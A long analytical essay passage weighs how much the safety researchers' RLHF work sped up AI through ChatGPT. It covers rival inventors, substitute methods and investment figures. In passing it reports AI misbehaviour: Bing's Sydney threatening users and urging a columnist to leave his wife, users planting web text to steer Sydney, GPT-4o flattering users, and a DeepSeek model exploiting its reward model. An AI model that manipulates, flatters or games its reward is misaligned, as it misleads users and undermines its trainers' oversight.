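Part of this disagreement is about who is missing from the imagined world. If Christiano alone had stayed out of RLHF, then Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and Schulman would all still have been around. Irving was already keen to try RLHF on language, so he would probably have got there within a year or so. If the whole safety community had decided against the method and campaigned against it, most of these people would have dropped out, and perhaps Schulman too. *p* is therefore much higher for one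 researcher than for the community. (Whether safety researchers may excuse themselves by pointing to one another is a moral question that no estimate of *p* can answer.)

### The missing pipelines

Habryka says he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano's involvement had not influenced. He says that no capabilities-focused laboratory outside OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic had an RLHF pipeline by the time of ChatGPT. He puts the time since GPT-3's release at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

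Taken literally, though, his claim is wrong. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which describes an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow. The researchers asked people to choose between the chatbot's replies and to try to trick it into breaking any of 23 rules. They trained reward models on both kinds of data and then fine-tuned the chatbot with reinforcement learning. A second large laboratory had thus built much the same kind of chatbot at almost the same time, as one would expect if RLHF was inevitable.

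But Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language, led the Sparrow project. *What just happened?* describes how little interest DeepMind took in language models before he arrived. Its leaders thought that a general intelligence would need a real or simulated body, and they paid little attention to GPT-2. Richard Ngo, who worked there at the time, remembers that the only language research in 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like worlds. He quotes Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote in *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had much larger models than it had released. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to be more ambitious. He also reproduced for them "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model,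 and Sparrow followed.

Ngo's essay also quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recalling that he had expected Sparrow to fail "because just using RL seemed too easy". The team went ahead anyway, and Hassabis now thinks that a real chatbot needed RLHF. He had little reason to make up a story in which he was wrong. If he remembers correctly, the head of the world's best-known reinforcement-learning laboratory had little hope for the method despite the published results. That makes it hard to argue that DeepMind would have used RLHF to build a chatbot just as early without Irving.

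DeepMind had some RLHF experience. Half of the 2017 paper's six authors worked there, and in 2019 two of them, Leike and Miljan Martic, worked with Ngo to train virtual characters to follow written instructions, partly with RLHF. A larger group later did similar work. So even if Irving had stayed at OpenAI, someone at DeepMind might eventually have tried the method on a chatbot. But that expertise also came from the safety researchers' original project, so Sparrow shows that RLHF could spread quickly when researchers who knew it changed laboratories, but is weak evidence that a laboratory would have invented it independently.

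Google's other AI researchers are a better test. Romal Thoppilan and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described a chatbot that they had improved with ratings from crowdworkers. The system wrote several replies, predicted how people would rate each one, threw out those that seemed unsafe and returned the best of the rest. They had human judgements and a model to predict them, and they stopped just short of reinforcement learning. The best version of WebGPT had done without it too, so Google was closer than Habryka allows. (Whether a chatbot like this could have done ChatGPT's job is a question about substitutes.)

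After ChatGPT, other companies soon released chatbots that used RLHF. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched Ernie Bot in March 2023 and listed RLHF among its techniques. That July, Meta released a chatbot trained on more than a million human comparisons. Hugo Touvron and colleagues (2023) write in *Llama 2* that many of the team had at first preferred to have people write example answers. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability among language researchers, they write, but the team came to think it was highly effective.

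The speed of this adoption gives Christiano some support, because it suggests that companies adopt RLHF within months once they see a commercial reason to. But these companies were copying a product they knew worked. Before ChatGPT they had only the papers, which explained the method in detail. In the more than two years between OpenAI's 2020 results on summaries and ChatGPT's release, no company without staff from the original projects is known to have built a general assistant with RLHF. Without the papers, they would presumably have taken even longer.

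### What simultaneous discovery shows

Christiano has said that, for technology in general, he tends to think fundamentals decide what gets built, while Habryka sees a larger role for chance. Sociologists have argued about this for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that once the necessary earlier inventions exist, someone will usually combine them.

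Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He thought that duplicate discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries with one known author would have had others if publication had not stopped them. Scientists usually drop a project when someone else publishes the result first. This may have happened with RLHF. After June 2017, a researcher with the same idea had good reason to cite Christiano and colleagues and build on their work, so we can infer little from the lack of later independent inventors about how many there would have been if they had not published.

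Lists of duplicates can't show how common they are, however, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person would ever have had. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Imagine a thousand blindfolded men who each reach into a tree with a thousand apples. On average two men will reach for the same apple in about 184 cases and three men in about 61. Merton had studied 264 multiple discoveries and found 179 made by two people or teams and 51 made by three, which is fairly close. In Price's orchard, a man who has chosen an apple can work out the chance that at least one other man chose it too:

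$$1 - \left(\tfrac{999}{1000}\right)^{999} \approx 0.63$$

If discoveries worked like this, a typical one would have had about a 63 percent chance of a duplicate. That is far from certain, even though the model fits the evidence for inevitability. RLHF was probably more likely to be duplicated than the average discovery, given how many people were working toward it.

The 63 percent also includes duplicates that arrive at any time, while *p* concerns only those that arrive at the same time. Only about a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, and about a third were spread over a decade or more. So even if other researchers were bound to develop an idea eventually, they might have taken years to do so.

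Two versions of the same idea may have different effects. Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) proposes studying this through simultaneous discoveries, since the idea is the same and only the surroundings differ. His *Made in Academia* (2018) found that when a university team and a company team made the same discovery at about the same time, inventors were 23 percent less likely to cite the university's paper in their patents than the company's. The two papers on summaries from September 2019 look like such a pair. Böhm's university group had the idea slightly earlier, but only OpenAI had a team that could apply it to GPT-3.

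### How likely, and how late

The table sets the safety researchers' main steps beside the nearest work by people with no evident tie to them.

| Step | Safety researchers | Nearest outside work | Outside work came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that learn games from human judgements | Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Deep TAMER, September 2017 | 3 months later |
| Language systems trained against a model of real human judgements | Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | over a year earlier |
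| General assistants trained with RLHF | Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Ernie Bot, March 2023 | a year later, after ChatGPT |

These gaps don't show how long the delay would have been without the safety researchers, because the outside teams could read those researchers' papers. For the general assistant, the delay would almost certainly have been longer than a year, since Baidu could learn from both the papers and ChatGPT.

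A rough calculation can rule out some answers. Suppose that outside companies were equally likely to build an RLHF assistant at any moment, with an average wait of *m* years. The chance that none would do so in *t* years is then

$$e^{-t/m}$$

About 2.2 years passed between OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries and ChatGPT. If the average wait for an outside assistant were six months, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 1 percent. The chance would be about 33 percent with an average wait of two years and about 64 percent with five. September 2021 may be a fairer starting point, because few outside companies had models of GPT-3's size before then. Starting there raises the chance for a six-month wait to about 10 percent. The record is therefore evidence against a very short delay, but it barely helps distinguish an average wait of two years from one of five.

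The argument against a long delay has to rest on other evidence. Other researchers were surely becoming more likely to develop RLHF, as Christiano says, because models were improving and companies had more to gain from making them useful. Translation and summarisation researchers already had small working versions, and Google had almost everything it needed by early 2022. It seems unlikely that all of them would have missed the last step for a decade.

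If the whole safety community had stayed out, someone would very probably have developed RLHF anyway, but *p* in the strict sense was close to zero for the version that went into ChatGPT. A delay of one to three years is a reasonable guess. If only Christiano had stayed out, a delay of a year or less seems more likely. These delays are the values of *D* in the earlier formula for the effect of a delay, (*b* − *h*)*D*.

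## Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Without the safety researchers' work, OpenAI in 2022 would still have had GPT-3.5, contractors, and customers who wanted a model that followed instructions. If others had taken one to three more years to develop RLHF, OpenAI would in the meantime have used a *substitute technique*, a different method that served the same purpose.

Rival inventors reduce the blame by raising *p*. A good substitute reduces it by lowering *H*, because a world without RLHF would still have had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Let *A* be all the acceleration that followed from ChatGPT's launch, and let *s* be the share of it that a chatbot built with the best substitute would have caused anyway. The harm that the RLHF researchers did through ChatGPT is then

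$$(1 - p)(1 - s)A$$

If *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, they caused a tenth of *A*. The credit needs a separate estimate, because a method that suits customers as well as RLHF does may be more or less useful to alignment researchers.

### Methods available in 2022

Engineers already knew how to make a language model follow instructions without RLHF. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes how a Google team made FLAN by taking a model with 137 billion parameters and training it further on more than 60 existing language datasets, rewritten as plain requests, such as to translate a phrase into Chinese. FLAN did much better than the original model on kinds of task left out of this training. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh et al., 2021) described a similar model, T0, which had only 11 billion parameters but often beat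 models up to 16 times its size.

Google's LaMDA, which generated several replies and returned the best one, was closer to ChatGPT. It could hold a person's attention. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it, said publicly that he believed it was sentient. But generating several replies for each one returned costs several times as much, which matters for a free service.

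Engineers can avoid that drawback by training a model to imitate the best-rated answers. OpenAI called its version of this method FeedME. Contractors scored a model's answers from 1 to 7, and engineers used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the answers that scored 7 and on answers written by people. Ouyang and colleagues also suggested having labellers edit a model's answers or write criticisms of them.

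RLHF also took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3, and supervised fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent. OpenAI's choice of RLHF for ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT needed it, since even a small improvement would have justified the extra computing.

### InstructGPT against its alternatives

The best measurements from the time come from the InstructGPT experiments. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to compare models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They tested plain GPT-3, which tends to continue a prompt instead of obeying it, and GPT-3 with a few worked examples in front of each prompt. Two researchers spent an hour each looking for good examples, and the team kept the set that their reward model scored highest.

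The supervised model learned from contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. For InstructGPT, the team added rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts and then used reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won when both models had 175 billion parameters.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% (± 4) |
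| GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 with fine-tuning on FLAN's datasets | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 with fine-tuning on T0's datasets | 79% (± 4) |

The 85 percent preference over plain GPT-3 is weak evidence about substitutes, because nobody would have launched plain GPT-3 as an assistant. The 73 percent preference over the supervised model matters most. It shows a real advantage for RLHF, but InstructGPT also had more human data. Each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gave the reward model between 6 and 36 comparisons. A company without RLHF could have used that labour to write more answers, or to find good answers for the model to imitate, so the gap between RLHF and the best substitute was probably smaller. But the supervised model also got some benefit from RLHF, because the researchers used the reward model to choose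 which version of it to keep.

Models trained on public datasets did worse than the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets' focus on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

Richard Ngo uses a more striking result against Christiano in *What just happened?*. Labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The larger model was plain GPT-3, but Ngo adds in brackets that it had been through supervised fine-tuning. If it had, RLHF would have beaten its main substitute even when the substitute was applied to a model more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues, who reported the result, write that the two models differ only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on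 human data, and that the result holds even with worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.

Ngo cites the chart at the front of the paper, which is easy to misread. It shows how often each model beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, but the small model's win described in the caption was over GPT-3. The 73 percent figure supports Ngo's general point that RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning, though much less dramatically.

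Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, thinks the result is probably overfit because OpenAI trained the model to satisfy its labellers' preferences. Ngo reports her objection in a footnote and finds it plausible, but says it doesn't change his point much. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for overfitting. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers they hadn't learned from with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for those they had.

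So InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. But the new labellers came from the same contracting firms, and paid labellers may have different preferences from the public. The labellers also compared answers side by side, while someone using a chatbot at home sees only one, so a 73 percent win rate may mean only a small difference in popularity.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

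In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for developers, and its announcement described RLHF. Many people therefore assumed that developers had spent the year using RLHF models. In late November OpenAI published an index of its models that showed otherwise. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, its best general model for most of 2022, with a different method, FeedME. OpenAI used RLHF with PPO for text-davinci-003, which it released on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT.

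Both models started from GPT-3.5, so comparing them comes close to comparing RLHF with a good substitute. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said he had seen head-to-head tests that suggested "real but modest effects". But text-davinci-003 came out eight months after the other model, and OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time. Newer data or other improvements may explain part of the difference, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of RLHF.

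The comparison might also understate RLHF's importance, because FeedME depends on human ratings too. Some commenters counted it as a form of RLHF. If they are right, the comparison measures only what PPO adds, and a world without any of the safety researchers' work might not have had FeedME either. However, picking out a model's best answers and training on them is a simple idea, and a company with contractors and a product to improve would probably have thought of it.

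Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-002 with the newer text-davinci-003. Scale supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in the result, but its findings were mixed. In one test, the models sorted 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6 percent of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2 percent. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the older model's, and about the same as the older model's with examples.

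The newer model could also write rhyming verse, which the older one largely failed to do. It was wordier too. When Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, the newer model used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older one.

This helps explain why people who knew the models well disagreed about when they had improved most. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, saw the big improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one after that. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Experienced developers could get good answers from the older model by writing careful prompts, but most of the people who tried ChatGPT had never written one.

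### The free chat window

Christiano attributes ChatGPT's success mainly to factors other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users rather than to serve developers, and had made it very easy to try. People had also failed to notice how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He expected this gap in perception to close soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. Another commenter thought a journalist or investor would have been about as impressed by a chatbot OpenAI had built with imitation and clever prompts.

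Habryka said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That is wrong, because ChatGPT also used a stronger underlying model. But text-davinci-002 also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3, and the public ignored it. The table lists what the main systems had in common.

| System | Released | Underlying model | RLHF | Public chat window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
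| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | No | No |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3 | No | Yes |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Bing Chat | February 2023 | GPT-4 | Disputed | Yes, with a waiting list |

The eight months that text-davinci-002 spent in near obscurity fit the chat window and RLHF explanations equally well, because the chat window and RLHF reached the public in the same week. The case for the chat window would be much stronger if OpenAI had released text-davinci-003 in March and it had gone unnoticed until November.

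BlenderBot 3 shows that a free chat window was not enough to make a chatbot succeed. Meta put it on the web for anyone in the United States, and it got attention mainly for insulting Mark Zuckerberg and repeating conspiracy theories. Habryka thinks the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that RLHF made this much easier to control. Christiano thinks their biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. BlenderBot 3 had neither GPT-3.5 nor RLHF, so its reception can't settle which of them is right.

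The two explanations also overlap. People using a chat window type a question without examples, and Scale measured text-davinci-003's biggest advantage on prompts of that kind, so RLHF probably helped ChatGPT more than it had helped developers.

### Sydney

The most useful comparison would be a free chatbot with a strong underlying model and no RLHF, and Bing Chat may have been one. Microsoft launched it in February 2023, and users soon learned that its internal name was Sydney. It argued with people about what year it was, threatened some of them, and told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

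Habryka took this as new evidence in his argument with Christiano under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed from Sydney's behaviour that Microsoft had not used RLHF. If so, Habryka said, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best method and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. He predicted Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the problem.

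Another commenter accepted Branwen's guess but thought Microsoft could have trained Sydney much better with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though they hadn't been through RLHF either. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried more supervised training without RLHF, Sydney would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT.

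A further reply in the thread explains how RLHF could matter a great deal to a product but show up only modestly in tests. Tests on ordinary tasks measure average answers, whereas a large company worries about the worst answers that hostile users can provoke. Suppose that a supervised chatbot says something appalling in one conversation in 10,000, and an RLHF chatbot in one in 100,000. A test with 100 conversations would almost certainly find nothing wrong with either. With a million conversations a day, the first would produce about 100 appalling ones daily and the second about 10. One commenter guessed that RLHF helps more in avoiding bad answers than in producing good ones, and that companies decide whether to launch largely on that basis. (Another pointed out that some users ask for five answers and keep the best, so the worst hardly matters to them.)

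The InstructGPT results don't support this argument, though it is a good one. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts likely to draw out toxic text, labellers found the supervised model the least toxic. They also liked its answers least, perhaps because they were very short. When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because its training had put helpfulness first. By contrast, OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's ability to reject inappropriate requests. RLHF makes a model better at whatever labellers reward, so its effect on the worst answers depends on whether anyone has asked labellers to penalise them.

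Sydney's failure was also less complete than Habryka suggests. Microsoft found that the problems came mostly in long conversations, and ten days after the launch it limited conversations to five turns. This was a crude fix that did not involve RLHF, but it kept the product running. In March, Microsoft announced that Bing as a whole had passed 100 million daily users.

Ngo states in *What just happened?* that Microsoft did not train Sydney with RLHF, and he counts Sydney's behaviour as evidence that ChatGPT needed RLHF. His claim about the training is more confident than the public record allows, because Microsoft has confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4 but has not published the details of its training. Sydney also read web pages as it talked, and some users planted text online to influence it. ChatGPT could not be influenced this way in 2022. Sydney's behaviour shows that a strong chat model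 can misbehave badly enough to alarm its owner, but it does not show that careful supervised training would have failed to prevent this.

### Evidence since 2023

In May 2023 *LIMA*, a paper by Chunting Zhou, Pengfei Liu and colleagues, came close to testing Christiano's claim that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65 percent of the time. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45 to 76 percent.

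Supervised fine-tuning could therefore produce average answers about as good as those of OpenAI's best RLHF model from the week of ChatGPT's launch. But LIMA was built on a newer model, and by 2023 the researchers knew what a good assistant sounded like. LIMA also gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of 30 sensitive prompts, which is consistent with imitation being good enough for typical answers but worse for the rare ones that get a company into trouble.

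The same month, Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that engineers could keep the human comparisons and drop the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, makes use of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty, then the best possible model π satisfies

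$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The reward model's loss function uses only that difference. Engineers can therefore put the right-hand side into the loss and train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summaries and single replies. Meta adopted it for Llama 3 in 2024.

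DPO shows that the reinforcement learning in RLHF was unnecessary. That doesn't mean OpenAI could have done without it in 2022, because DPO wasn't published until 2023. Its inventors also derived it from the RLHF objective, which they wouldn't have had if RLHF had never been developed.

The Llama 2 team's experience in 2023 is better evidence that comparisons matter. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting written answers after about 27,500, because their model's own answers were often as good as the contractors', and collected comparisons instead. People can recognise better answers than they can write, so a model that only imitates their writing may not surpass it. The team credited RLHF with much of their model's writing ability. But in most rounds of training, instead of using PPO, they had the model write several answers, picked the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned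 on it. This method is much like FeedME, except that a reward model does most of the rating.

More recently, laboratories have also used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. A computer can give the reward, so nobody has to predict what people will like. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model this way without using human preferences. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then added supervised fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning, with rewards for human preferences only in the last few hundred steps. The final round barely changed the model's mathematics and coding scores, but it added about 25 and 17 points to its scores on two tests of how much users would like its answers. DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because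 the model began to exploit the reward model.

Preferences still affect how a chatbot treats people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI attributed the behavior partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a 2026 comment under *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic thought that very capable models are valuable even when they are not well aligned, and called alignment a "secondary" axis of competition between AI companies.

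This division of labour does not apply to 2022, when training on human preferences probably mattered more to ChatGPT's success than it would to a new model's today. ChatGPT won its first users by being pleasant and easy to talk to, which no program could check. Developers now pay for models that can do hard technical work, and checkable rewards help with that.

Christiano later added a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* saying that RLHF is great but people overestimate how much it changes a system's behaviour compared with the alternatives. For average answers, the evidence mostly supports him. If OpenAI had put a FeedME model in a free chat window in late 2022, it would probably have had a hit, though with more embarrassing moments. The main doubt is whether those moments would have led OpenAI to restrict or withdraw the model. A reasonable range for *s* is 0.5, if they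 often would have, to 0.9, if a few simple safeguards would have been enough. Since *p* was close to zero for the version of RLHF used in ChatGPT, the safety researchers as a group would then be responsible for a tenth to a half of the acceleration ChatGPT caused.

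## How many weeks of AI progress were at stake

A tenth to a half of the acceleration that ChatGPT caused could be a lot or very little, depending on the size of that acceleration, *A*. People measure *A* by how much earlier subsequent AI arrives than it would have without ChatGPT. If a certain kind of AI arrives in March instead of April, then ChatGPT accelerated it by a month.

ChatGPT may have brought forward popular chatbots by many months but powerful AI by only a few weeks, because other companies would have launched their own chatbots and investors would have noticed those instead. The estimates below are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A 1 percent speed-up in progress that lasts two years puts AI about a week further ahead.

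### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka and Christiano made the most detailed attempt at an estimate in early 2023, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka started by guessing that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, on top of whatever GPT-3 had caused, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

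Christiano objected that causes counted this way would add up to far more than the total effect. He asked how much Habryka would attribute to OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and several other factors that had clearly mattered. Together these account for 100 percent of the variance in AI investment, he wrote, "not 100000%". He also expected people to find out soon anyway how good language models were, so he thought it would be more reasonable to ask how much investment had happened earlier than it otherwise would have, and how much earlier.

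He then asked Habryka to estimate total AI investment. Habryka guessed that it would be $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent within companies such as Google. He thought that investment varied by about 50 percent from year to year and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did. On those estimates, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on product performance, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that to be responsible for $10 billion. Habryka found this plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

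Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. Ten billion dollars was only 2 to 5 percent of a total counted that way, and he said he was probably happy to agree to that. He guessed that a rise of 2 to 5 percent in total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. His overall estimate for the release of ChatGPT was one to four weeks.

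If progress were proportional to investment, 2 to 5 percent more money for one year would gain 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress. Christiano's figure is lower, at less than a week, which makes sense if each extra dollar buys less progress than the one before.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Most of the gap between his estimate and Christiano's one or two weeks comes from his view that the money ChatGPT attracted would fund work aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI spending does, making it three to five times as harmful per dollar. That multiplier raises Christiano's estimate to between 3 and 10 weeks. Habryka also expected the new money to attract more money, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. If ChatGPT had a 90 percent chance of speeding up AI by 3 weeks and a 10 percent chance of speeding it up by 60, the average would be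 almost 9 weeks, so someone could roughly agree with Christiano about the most likely outcome and still reach an average within Habryka's range.

Christiano said he hadn't thought about the question much, and Habryka said he had huge uncertainty about how much more each dollar of AGI research accelerates things. Another commenter thought Habryka's totals were inflated. The commenter calculated that if four big companies each spent $50 billion, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when their whole workforces were roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups would bring the total to $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be nearly 7 percent of that.

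Both men also thought that an estimate in weeks left out something important. Christiano suspected that more people entering the field mattered more than the dates. Habryka worried most about the number of companies racing, because regulation would be harder to pass with both Google and Microsoft committed to AI.

### Why the effects can add up to more than the whole

Christiano later pointed out a mistake in his own objection. Effect sizes don't add up to 100 percent the way variances do. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation, which describes a typical distance, is the square root of the variance. When causes are independent, their variances add.

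Suppose that a hundred independent causes each push AI investment up or down by $10 billion. Each has a variance of 10², so the standard deviation of the total, in billions of dollars, is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

It is quite possible for a hundred different things each to have changed investment by $10 billion, even though investment typically varies by only $100 billion. The sizes of the hundred effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, but in any given year most of the pushes up and down cancel out.

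Habryka agreed that he had also been getting the maths a bit wrong. He had assumed his claim required ChatGPT to account for 8 to 20 percent of the variation due to products, but if his $50 billion to $125 billion is a standard deviation, an effect of $10 billion explains only 0.6 to 4 percent of the variance. That makes his claim easier to defend than he had made it look, but it only removes an objection to the $10 billion figure and gives no evidence for it. The causes on Christiano's list are also not independent, since ChatGPT could hardly have existed without OpenAI.

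### Christiano's own work

Christiano estimated the effect of his research separately from the effect of releasing ChatGPT, in a footnote he added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after publishing it. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

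The estimate of a few days covers Christiano's own work on language models, whether or not it led to ChatGPT. The estimate of one to four weeks covers a company's decision to release a product, including everything that made the product successful. A critic who blames Christiano personally for 8 to 16 weeks is holding him responsible for the work of everyone who contributed to ChatGPT. Saying that RLHF sped up AI progress by only a few days leaves out everyone else who worked on RLHF, which is a mistake a defender might make.

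Christiano accepts that a few days is in some sense a big acceleration and should not be dismissed, but he thinks RLHF is the wrong target for criticism. To him, the strongest case against the safety researchers is that they helped to train language models at all. Habryka's guesses are broadly consistent with this, because he thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. One commenter under *What just happened?* estimated that everything the AI safety community has done, including its part in the leading AI companies, accelerated AI by at most 24 to 48 months.

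### From ChatGPT to RLHF

The acceleration due to RLHF through ChatGPT is (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*A*. The table gives a low, middle and high value for each factor, and the last column shows how much the result changes when only that factor varies.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Resulting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, weeks due to ChatGPT's release | 1 | 4 | 16 | 2 to 30 days |
| 1 − *s*, RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 to 13 days |
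| 1 − *p*, the part that others would not have supplied in time | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 7 to 8 days |

The values for *A* run from the bottom of Christiano's range to the top of Habryka's. RLHF's share comes from the comparison with substitutes such as FeedME. The last factor is high because almost nobody outside the safety researchers' circle was close to giving OpenAI the same method by 2022. This factor must not include the chance that another company would have launched a popular chatbot soon afterwards. Christiano already allowed for that in his estimate of *A*, so including it here would discount the harm twice.

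The middle values give 4 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about a week. The result ranges from about half a day with every factor at its lowest to eight weeks with every factor at its highest. *A* has by far the largest effect. Whether others would have developed RLHF, a much-debated question, hardly changes the result for the safety researchers as a group.

The value of *p* matters much more when estimating one person's effect. If Christiano alone had not worked on RLHF, his colleagues would probably still have had it ready by late 2022 or soon after, so 1 − *p* might be 0.3. The middle estimate then drops to two or three days. That is close to his own guess, but the match is partly luck because he was also counting other work.

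The factors are probably not independent. If a chatbot without RLHF would have embarrassed any company that launched one, RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect would be large. *A* would be large too, because no rival could have drawn the public's attention to AI soon afterwards without RLHF. The factors tend to be high or low together, which makes extreme answers more likely than the table suggests. Habryka, for example, credits RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which comes to at least four to eight weeks on his figures.

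### Investment since 2022

Some of the investment that Habryka and Christiano were guessing about is now on record. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's research institute HAI, tracks the money going into AI companies through private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. It leaves out what companies such as Google spend on their own AI work. The figures are in billions of dollars.

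| Year | Total | Private investment only |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 |

Habryka's guess of about $100 billion for startups in 2023 was very accurate. The figures don't show whether he was also right about spending inside the big companies, which was the larger and less certain part of his estimate.

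Total AI investment fell by $52 billion, about a fifth, in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Comparing investment before and after the launch doesn't isolate ChatGPT's effect, because the decline had already started and three-quarters of the 2023 drop came from acquisitions. Without ChatGPT, investment might have fallen further.

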